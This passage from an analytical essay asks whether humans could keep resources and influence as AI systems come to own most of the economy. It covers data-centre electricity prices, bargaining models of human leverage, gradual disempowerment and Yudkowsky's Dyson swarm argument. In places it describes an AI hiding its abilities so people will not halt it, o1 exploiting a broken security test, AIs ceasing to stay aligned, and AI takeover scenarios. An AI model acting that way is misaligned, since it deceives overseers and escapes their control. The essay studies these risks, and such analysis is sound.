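of the land. Suppose people have 1% of total income and spend 20% of it on land, while machines spend only 0.1% of theirs. People then get 67% of the land. But if their share of income fell to 0.01%, they would get 2%. A weak demand from machines delays the squeeze, and prevents it only if machines stop spending more on land as they get richer.

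People could also give up other things to buy land. If they had 1% of all income and spent all of it on land, while machines spent 10% of theirs, people would get about 9% of the land.

How much land machines need depends largely on where their energy comes from. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying another 20 terawatts, as much as the world uses now, would take about 200 million hectares. That area equals 4% of the world's farmland, but many of the solar farms could be built in desert. Supplying fifty times current use would take two-thirds of all the land on Earth. Fusion plants would need far less space, leaving more room for farms.

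Food might not need much land either. Pueyo himself expects very advanced technology to reduce most shortages of materials and living things to a shortage of energy, because enough energy can recover scattered minerals or make substitutes for scarce crops. The price of food would then follow the price of energy. But if waste heat stopped growth on Earth at roughly 10,000 terawatts, and people and machines spent the same fraction of their income on energy, people would need to receive 0.2% of total income to buy the 20 terawatts they use today. They would need 0.008% to match the energy their bodies burn, before counting losses in turning power into food.

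Moving growth off Earth would remove much of this competition, because machines orbiting the Sun don't take up any land. Total income could then grow a trillionfold without making Earth's land more expensive, provided that the machines' owners didn't want more of it. Some might, since a person who got rich from solar collectors in space could still want to buy coastal land on Earth.

### Owners and tenants

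A rise in rent that ruins tenants also makes landowners richer. In the table, the annual rent on one hectare rises from 0.01 to 100, as much as everyone together earned at the start. A tenant whose wages rose a hundredfold can then afford only a hundredth of the plot he used to rent. An owner can collect the higher rent or keep living on the land as before.

If people own the land, their share of income can't fall to zero. Let Y be total income and E the fixed income people have from other sources. If people own all the land and everyone spends a fraction a of their income on it, people collect aY in rent, so

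human share = (E + aY) / Y = E / Y + a

As total income grows, E / Y shrinks towards zero but a stays the same. If a is 10% and people own all the land, they keep at least 10% of total income, however rich the machines get. If they own half the land, they keep at least 5%.

Pueyo doubts that owning companies would protect people in this way, because firms that pay dividends would grow more slowly than firms that keep all their earnings, and would lose out to them. His argument is weaker for land. As long as the law protects landowners, a company that needs a site has to pay for it, no matter how fast the company grows.

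Most people own little land, though. A family that owns its home is safe from rising rents but still has to buy food, usually grown on someone else's farmland. Where governments tax land by its market value, a family with a fixed income might also have to sell its home to pay the tax.

### What happened to horses

People who fear that machines will price humans out of the economy often point to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924. He notes that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

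When tractors replaced horses, a horse's earnings fell below the cost of keeping it, but a fixed income would still have bought its feed. Tractors ran on oil, so they didn't compete with horses for oats, and replacing horses freed about a quarter of American cropland for other uses. AI could reduce what a fixed income buys, because data centres and households buy the same electricity.

Horses also had no income apart from their keep and owned no land, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. People can own property, vote and have children without an employer's permission. So the fate of horses shows only what could happen to people who depended entirely on wages and had no rights.

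### Electricity bills as a test

Electricity supply is harder to expand than the supply of shirts, but easier than the supply of land. Companies can build more power stations, but construction takes years, and meanwhile new buyers compete for the existing supply. Data centres have therefore given economists a small test of what happens when machines and households need the same resource.

Household electricity prices in the United States rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's charitable arm, finds that the causes differ by region. In California, wildfire costs make up about 17% of what utilities need to collect from customers. Inflation-adjusted prices rose in 27 states between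 2019 and 2025 and fell in 23. A higher bill alone therefore does not show that data centres are to blame.

Economists also have to separate the wholesale price, which power stations receive, from the price on a household's bill, which also includes the fixed cost of wires and equipment. Suppose a grid sells a million megawatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $100 million a year and pays power stations $40 per megawatt-hour. Customers pay $140 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year, which forces the grid to use costlier power stations and raises the wholesale price to $50. But the fixed costs are spread over more electricity and fall from $100 to $80 per megawatt-hour, so customers pay $130. If the grid also had to spend $40 million a year on new lines and power stations, customers would pay $162.

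Data centres have already raised US wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6%, according to *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026). The paper modelled the US power supply hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, ranking fossil-fuel power stations by running cost to find the cheapest way to meet demand with and without data centres. Prices rose by more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres. In Texas, which has the second most, they added less than $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because Texas led the country in building new supply.

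Kay and colleagues estimate that this moved $12.6 billion from wholesale buyers to the owners of power stations, on top of the extra cost of generating the electricity. Like landowners, these companies gained because they already owned something that became scarcer. More than half of the transfer was in areas where regulators base prices on costs, so customers there should eventually get the money back.

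### Have households paid more?

Studies disagree about whether data centres have raised household electricity bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds that they have lowered bills. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the 1947 US interstate highway plan. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways, so states with more planned miles attracted more data centres for reasons that should have little to do with today's electricity prices, after accounting for population and economic output.

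By this method, doubling a state's data-centre capacity between 2015 and 2024 cut household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres built from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's price by about 6%, but their estimate using only those years is half as large, which would imply a cut of about 3%. The highway plan also only weakly predicts where data centres are in the full sample, and comparing each state with its own past gives an effect close to zero. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies largely fund.

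A University of Southern California study found a small increase instead. Shon Hiatt, one of its researchers, summarises it in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the energy think tank NCEA. Wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data centre arrived in a pricing zone. Doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in household prices, or less than $1 a month. The rise occurred mainly at small cooperatives and city-owned utilities, which are less able to protect themselves against wholesale prices. Customers of the big investor-owned companies saw no clear change.

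Researchers at Rutgers University also found no clear effect of data centres on bills when they compared whole utility territories, where rates are set. One estimate was an increase of 35 cents a month and another was a decrease of $2, but neither differs reliably from zero (Rutgers Policy Lab, 2026). Bills seemed higher in some places four or five years after a data centre opened, but that pattern did not clearly appear across whole utilities.

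The largest increase in electricity prices comes from a Georgia Tech working paper that compared county prices in the three years before and after a data centre opened. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) review it and ten other studies in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*. They report that household prices rose by 3.6% and industrial prices by 6.6%, but only in areas where costs were less likely to spread into neighbouring counties. They also point out that the typical data centre in the sample used at most 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the size of the largest ones now.

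Large users can lower other people's bills by paying more than they cost to serve. E3, Beer and colleagues' firm, studied Amazon data centres in four utility territories and found that each paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. The firm also found no evidence that households in Virginia were subsidising data centres. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and read it before publication, so its emphasis calls for some caution. But the independent studies also find that effects on household bills up to 2024 or 2025 were small compared with the 29% rise in average US electricity prices between 2019 and 2025.

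### When supply can't keep up

Most of those studies cover years when the grid had capacity to spare. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, now has little to spare. It holds auctions in which power station owners promise to have their plants available when demand peaks, and customers pay for this as well as for the electricity they use. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26 and has been above $320 since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Beer and colleagues attribute about half of the first rise to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to changes such as new market rules and power station closures.

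PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres, according to Utility Dive. Much of that is for data centres that don't exist yet, which accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction (Utility Dive). Households don't pay all of this, because some suppliers own power stations or have contracts at other prices (PJM, 2026). Still, some customers are paying more because of competition from data centres that haven't been built.

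Supply has been slow to grow in response to these prices. Before the December auction, PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts and attributed nearly 5,100 of those to data centres (PJM, 2025). The next auction, in July 2026, brought in only 525 megawatts from new power stations and upgrades, according to PJM's *2028/2029 BRA Results Report*. New Jersey's investigators say investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centres will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

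*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) examines how long power supply takes to catch up with demand. New generating capacity in a county appeared to rise about three years after its first data centre opened, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

A three-year delay in supply matters far more when demand grows quickly. If demand grows at a rate g and supply lags by T years, demand exceeds supply by a factor of e^(gT). US electricity demand grew by 2.6% in 2024. At that rate, a three-year delay leaves demand 8% ahead of supply. At 15% a year, demand would be 57% ahead, and prices would have to rise until some buyers stopped buying. Electricity can therefore be scarce, like land, for as long as demand grows fast, even though companies can always build more power stations.

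Utilities can avoid the delay by building early, but if the expected data centres never come, other customers have to pay for the unused equipment. To prevent this, some states now make large users sign long contracts or pay minimum bills. Kay and colleagues expect data centres to raise wholesale prices by about 20% by 2028 if companies build a moderate number, and by 50% if they build all those announced and run them constantly. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the savings they found.

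### Voters and the price cap

Americans increasingly blame data centres for higher electricity prices, though economists have not yet agreed. The share who did so in a Heatmap poll rose from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later, as NCEA reports. Electricity costs were a key issue in the November 2025 governor's elections in New Jersey and Virginia, according to Fortune (2025). In Georgia, Democrats took two seats from Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity rates. A retired nurse there, who was using a food bank so she could pay her bills, told E&E News that she had never heard of the commission until campaigners came to her apartment complex.

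Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025) suggested that the issue might matter in the 2026 midterms too. Candidates of both parties did campaign on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

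By then, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had already sued PJM over rising costs and won a settlement that capped prices in its capacity auctions. Without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been $554.72 per megawatt-day instead of $325, Techstrong.it reports. The cap saved customers money, but it could not increase the supply of electricity, and PJM bought less capacity than its reliability standard calls for.

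## Can people with a tiny share protect what they have?

The cap on PJM's prices was a political remedy for a cost customers couldn't avoid in the market. Property law and pension rights also protect people only while somebody enforces them. If AI systems or their owners held nearly all the world's resources, they could afford more lawyers, lobbyists and weapons than everyone else combined. People might then be unable to get the rules enforced, so keeping even a fixed amount of resources could depend on having a large enough share of the total.

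### Two kinds of leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. People have leverage if the AI needs something they supply, or if they can make a breakdown in relations costly. The AI would accept such a deal only if

share people need < (1 − θ) + γ

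Here θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, and γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything the AI could produce.

Suppose people need 5% of all resources to stay as well off as before. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without them gains by letting them have 5%. If it would lose only 2% without them, and they could destroy another 1%, it would lose 3% by refusing, so refusing is better for it. Even when a good deal is possible, a tough enough bargainer can push people down to what they would have if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI.

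Growth in the total energy supply doesn't by itself weaken people in this model. Suppose people need 20 terawatts, the AI no longer needs people, and the damage they could do would be as bad for the AI as losing 30 terawatts. The AI is better off leaving them alone whether the total is 2,000 terawatts or 2 million. But if the AI learns to do ten times as much with each watt, the same damage is only as bad as losing 3 terawatts, and taking the 20 becomes worthwhile. Better defences against sabotage would have a similar effect. The share matters indirectly, because whoever has most of the resources can do most of the research that produces such advantages.

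A fixed amount of human help can also lose influence as the number of AI systems grows. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes AI systems that have a reason to stay aligned with people because people help restore them after damaging shocks. If people can restore 1,000 systems and there are only 1,000, that help is valuable to each of them. If there are a million, it is worth a thousandth as much to each, and serving people may no longer be worthwhile. The loss of alignment can then be permanent if AI systems can recover from shocks and multiply on their own. If they can't, their numbers can't grow without limit.

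### Why governments need their citizens

Governments depend on their citizens, which gives even powerless people some protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence, as much as voting, has kept states roughly in line with what people want. Governments need taxpayers who earn enough to pay, so they have a reason to build schools. They need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. They also need most people to obey the law without being forced to, since no state can watch everybody.

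AI could weaken a government's need for its people. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and better surveillance could make voluntary obedience less important. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because each company or ministry would replace people when machines did the job better or more cheaply, and those that held back would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

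"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or shelter even though the world as a whole is rich. The first could lead to the second, because people who had lost their influence couldn't do much if conditions got worse. Generous welfare payments wouldn't necessarily help. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, but it would lose that incentive if they lived on its payments, and they would have to keep its goodwill.

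Rudolf Laine argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that since the Industrial Revolution, a country that wanted to be strong has needed educated workers, a prosperous middle class and enough freedom for science to flourish. Ambitious states therefore had a reason to treat their people well. A state whose strength came from AI would compete better with its rivals by spending on AI instead of on people. Strikes and the threat of a military coup would lose their force because the state would no longer need its workers or soldiers. Laine thinks democracy is people's best protection, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

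The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes land as scarce for most of history and people as disposable. That fits Laine's view that rulers treat people better when they are scarce and valuable. But peasants and slaves did nearly all the work in those societies, and being needed as a group gave them little protection. Mohseni's model may explain why. If an employer can replace any worker with another, the workers undercut each other until each gets no more than he would without a deal. Workers have leverage only if they can withhold their labour together.

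### What oil wealth does to governments

A government with enough oil can pay its bills without taxing its citizens much, so oil-rich countries offer a partial test of what happens when a state needs its people less. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example, but researchers disagree about what the data show.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, so they followed each country over time, with some records going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some tests pointed slightly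 the other way.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. That fits the theory well, since oil income makes a government less dependent on taxpayers only if the government receives it. The late start also leaves only a few decades in which to test the effect.

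Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. Perhaps institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are strong before it arrives, which would be good news for today's democracies. But Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and serve in the army, so their government has continued to depend on them.

Qatar comes close to not needing its citizens' labour. Qataris pay no tax on their wages and receive free schooling and health care, but they can't vote out the ruling family. Migrants make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce and have far fewer rights than the citizens, although the economy would stop without them. So a ruling group can take better care of people it doesn't need than of the workers it depends on. But Qatar's rulers have ties of family, religion and nationality to its citizens, and AI systems might have no comparable ties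 to people.

Oil states are therefore weak evidence that citizens would end up poor, and somewhat stronger evidence that they could lose their say in government. Even these states need human soldiers and officials, as every government so far has.

### Would companies still need customers?

One argument that companies could never abandon people is that someone has to buy what they make. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AI automated most jobs and wages collapsed, and whether companies would stop investing if they expected weak demand.

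But companies can also sell to each other. A mine can buy robots and a robot factory can buy metal without either selling anything to a household. Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) describes a model economy of firms and machines that grows with no human consumption. Suppose an economy has 100 robots, which can build 30 more each year, while 10 wear out. If people use half of the robots' building capacity for consumer goods, the robots build only 15 new ones and their number grows by 5%. If people buy nothing, it grows by 20%. There still has to be demand for the extra robots, but a fund instructed to grow forever would be enough.

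People would lose leverage as customers long before they stopped buying altogether. A boycott by all of them could ruin a company that sold them 70% of its output, but might barely affect one that sold them 1%. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that a fully automated economy should produce what people want, judged by what they buy. That is a sensible goal for the economy's designers, but people would need some other source of power to make them adopt it.

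As people's share of sales shrinks, they lose leverage as customers, but they can still find suppliers, because supply depends mostly on how much they can pay. A bakery whose customers spend as much as they do now can still cover its costs, however large the rest of the economy grows, unless richer buyers drive up the price of land and energy.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which a slow-growing human economy continues alongside a booming AI economy. The human share of the total shrinks towards zero, although inequality among people might stay fairly low. This assumes that AI systems respect human property rights.

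### Weak groups that have kept their rights

Many people who can't work already receive a secure income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, although employers don't value their labour highly. They conclude that such transfers could in principle continue indefinitely after AGI.

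Pensioners are too favorable an example, because they have other kinds of power. They vote in large numbers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. An AI system has no reason to expect to become human. Support for people with severe disabilities from birth is more encouraging, since most taxpayers know they will never be in that position. But taxpayers and the people they support are still members of the same species, and often of the same family.

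Small states have sometimes survived for generations beside much stronger neighbours. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people, or one in 200,000 of the world's population. It abolished its army in 1868 and stayed independent through both world wars. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were larger and had armies, but the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940 because it wanted their territory. Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, but other strong countries drove it out about seven months later. A weak state's safety seems to depend less on its size than on whether a stronger state wants what it has and whether other states would object.

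Native Americans in the United States had land that stronger neighbours wanted. In 1887 they held about 138 million acres, much of it guaranteed by treaty. Congress then began dividing the reservations into private plots and selling the "surplus" to settlers, and many owners later lost their plots through sales or unpaid taxes. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million acres. The United States had a strong tradition of private property throughout, and its government used property law to take the land.

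If AI systems could get most of what they wanted in space, they might leave human holdings on Earth alone, as Liechtenstein's larger neighbors leave it alone. If growth stayed on Earth, people would own land and energy sources that AI systems could use, and their holdings might be more like Native American reservations, which lost land that settlers wanted.

### Would machines need property law?

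AI systems that traded with one another would need rules about who owned what. If some seized human property, the rest might wonder whether theirs would be next. The less people owned, the less anyone would gain by breaking the rules to take it, so a tiny share could even make people safer. Trammell and Ho describe a similar system among the rich today. If one wealthy citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay.

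Mohseni traces an older version of this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. Under such a law, Hanson argued, people could live in retirement on what they own. Mohseni replies that a party obeys the law only while that is worth more to it than breaking it. AI systems might gain a great deal from trading honestly with each other but nothing from trading honestly with people.

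The argument therefore depends on whether AI systems could exclude people without weakening the rules among themselves. American settlers took Native American land without coming to doubt the titles to their own farms, and the line between humans and machines would be at least as easy to draw. Excluding people would be harder if human and AI property were mixed together, for example if both owned shares in the same thousands of companies. Taking the human shares would then mean altering the ownership records that everyone else relied on.

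Laws also need somebody to enforce them. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies can adapt to AI, opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back people who want power. Madison proposed dividing power so that each branch of government could resist the others. The equivalent here might be several rival AI systems or companies, each with a reason to stop the others from seizing property.

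### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel argue that people can have real power by being necessary for production or by being able to destroy it, and that many people could keep the second kind after losing the first. They think it should be possible to spread that power widely enough for people to demand a say, but not so widely that anyone could bring down the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

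It is hard to find a form of disruption that is both strong enough to matter and safe to hand out. Trammell and Patel mention that AI could put threats such as engineered viruses within more people's reach, but nobody would want to base a constitution on that kind of threat. Trammell and Ho discuss a milder version, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment and has a device that can shut it down. Using these "kill switches" would be like a strike in which machines stop working instead of people. Trammell and Ho accept that the idea might sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches would put vital infrastructure at risk.

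A fixed number of switches would also give people less leverage as the economy grew. Suppose people could shut down half of all machines today. If the total grew tenfold and none of the new machines had switches, people could shut down only 5%. To keep their leverage, they would need a rule requiring switches on a fixed percentage of all machines, including those that AI systems built for themselves.

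Mohseni explains that a party whose power is growing can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to break them. People who foresaw this might halt the development of more capable AI, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding commitment would solve the problem, but people would have to get it while they could still halt development. They might misjudge how long they had, since an AI that expected people to halt it for being too capable would have a reason to hide its abilities.

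### Does losing influence matter if people are comfortable?

Most people already have very little influence. One voter rarely decides an election, one shopper doesn't move prices, and few people have any say in which technologies companies develop. People still find meaning in family, friends and hobbies. Most descendants of aristocrats who lost political power live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. If distant AI officials and bankers replaced distant human ones, many people might not notice much difference.

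This leaves out what people can do together. *Human empowerment in an AI society* separates an individual's loss of agency from humanity's loss of the ability to steer its future. In a country with 100 million voters, taking away one person's vote would almost never change who governs, but taking away everyone's would let a government stay in office however badly it ruled. Contented people who have no influence themselves still benefit from the influence of millions of others. The aristocrats' descendants were also protected as citizens of countries that other people governed, but a humanity that had lost its influence would have no other people to rely on.

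AI company leaders argued about a version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

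Leaders at rival companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI. His comparison illustrates how people could be comfortable without having control, since an owner can feed and house a Labrador well and still decide whether it breeds.

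Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

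Amodei and his rivals publicly agree that human control matters even if AI would make better decisions. They disagree more about who is serious about it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as everyone else. His own distinction between delegating tasks and delegating decisions may be hard to maintain, because gradual disempowerment happens one task at a time. A legislature that let AI research a bill, draft it, estimate its cost and explain it to voters would have delegated only tasks, but its members might no longer be making the decision.

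Many people in the AI industry may expect humans to lose control to AI without wanting it. Dean Ball calls this belief a "silent consensus", and said in a lecture at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully kind AI was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying (Teslo, *Handing over humanity*, 2026).

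On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further than most in treating people's relative position as important in itself, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Promising people a comfortable income, however large, would not meet that standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that AI companies reject handing control to AI without having a better plan. He knows of only one less bad alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

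## Would powerful AIs leave humans a tiny fraction because it is cheap?

If people couldn't defend what they had, their survival would depend on whether AI systems chose to let them keep it. A tiny human share might make that more likely, because the less people need relative to the total, the less AI systems would give up by sparing them. An AI that collected nearly all of the Sun's light would lose less than a billionth of it by leaving Earth its usual sunlight. Supporters of faster AI development often make this argument, according to Yudkowsky, who published a reply in September 2024.

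### The $77 argument

Earth intercepts 4.54 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who heads the luxury-goods group LVMH, and gets $77.18. Arnault could easily afford that, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. An AI that left a gap for Earth in a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would likewise have slightly less energy for its other goals. If it cared about nothing on Earth, it would have no reason to accept even that loss.

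People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault thought an Oreo was worth that much, he could buy one elsewhere for far less.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a powerful AI would trade with humans rather than take their resources. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 of each. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45. But the example leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land and uses it more productively. Similarly, an AI might get more from using Earth's sunlight itself than from trading with people on Earth.

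The argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight, since an AI satisfied with a few gigawatts would never build a swarm. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems because those earn more. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the software and made it print the answer. This shows that o1 persisted at an assigned task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources. Still, one system that wanted them could be enough if the others couldn't stop it.

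Yudkowsky says he is answering only the idea that superintelligent AIs with no concern for people would leave them alone because the solar system is large. He accepts that an AI that did care could easily keep everyone alive. He also doesn't claim that Arnault never gives money away. Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, but we can infer little about what he wants from the size of his fortune.

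One critic of the essay suggested a closer comparison. Suppose Arnault took over a small business that earned its founder $77 a year and expanded it until it made $170 billion a year. If the founder asked to keep her $77 a year so that she wouldn't starve, he would probably agree. This version is fairer in one way, because people would also be asking to keep something they already had. But Arnault would agree out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, and Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that has neither.

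### What would sparing Earth cost?

The figure of 4.54 × 10^-10 counts only the light that hits Earth. A gap in the swarm would have to be much larger, because the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth and light reaches Earth from its whole disc. Suppose the collectors are at Mercury's distance from the Sun, as Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose in *Eternity in six hours*. Light travelling from the Sun's disc to Earth then passes through a circle with radius

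h = R_Sun (1 − r / d) + R_Earth (r / d) ≈ 429,000 km

where r is the collectors' distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres, and d is Earth's. A gap of that size takes up h² / 4r² of the sphere on which the collectors lie. If the builders instead kept a ring clear all the way round, so that Earth had sunlight wherever it was in its orbit, the ring would take up h / r of the sphere.

| What the builders give up | Fraction of the Sun's output | Same fraction of $170 billion |
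|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits Earth | 0.000000045% | $77 |
| A gap that follows Earth | 0.0014% | $2.3 million |
| A ring that is always clear | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

Online estimates that treat the Sun as a point put the ring at only 0.004%.

A permanently clear ring is also hard to arrange, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Each collector would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed through the ring. But if collectors could do that, they could instead turn only when they were between the Sun and Earth, so the builders would need only the smaller gap.

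Most of the light that passed through either opening would miss Earth, and other collectors could catch it further out, but they would send some heat back towards Earth. A complete swarm beyond Earth's orbit would be deadly, warming the planet by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. But Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. The ring would let through less than a fifth of that power, so careful builders could reduce the cost of the lost light towards the $77 figure.

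They would also have to deal with waste heat from the main swarm. Collectors that used their energy on board would turn nearly all of it into heat and radiate it as infrared. If they radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets in sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat gives a warming of more than 50 °C in that case. The builders could prevent this by pointing their radiators away from Earth or by putting up a screen that reflected infrared. Neither would use much of the Sun's output, but an AI that left a gap and did nothing else would make Earth uninhabitable.

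Earth's share of the nearby rock and metal is much larger than its share of the sunlight, since it has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of mirrors needs only Mercury, which has less than 3% of the four planets' mass, because the mirrors could be half a millimetre thick or thinner. An AI that wanted solid material for other purposes would give up far more by leaving Earth alone than one that wanted only sunlight.

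### How soon could a swarm block the light?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight they collect becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. After five years of processing, half the material becomes new collectors, which send back power to lift more.

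On these assumptions, one square metre of collector collects enough energy in five years to launch the material for about 670 more. Six rounds of growth at that rate would turn one square kilometre into enough collectors to surround the Sun. Most of Mercury would disappear in the last four years. People on Earth might therefore notice almost no change in sunlight for decades and then lose it within a few years.

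The timetable is probably too fast. If the machines gave off as much heat on Mercury as the energy needed to lift most of the planet in four years, its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate that heat away. The Sun's surface is at 5,778 kelvin, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021). The machines would need vast radiators or a much slower schedule. Slower construction would give people more time, but it wouldn't change the fraction of sunlight the builders gave up by leaving a gap.

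An AI that planned to spread beyond the solar system could lose more from delaying its expansion than from leaving sunlight for humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

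Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support that estimate. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies, up to 13 billion light years away. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so each year of delay shortens that range by about one light year. On average, the AIs would lose about one of the four billion galaxies for each year they delayed.

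### Would slight concern be enough?

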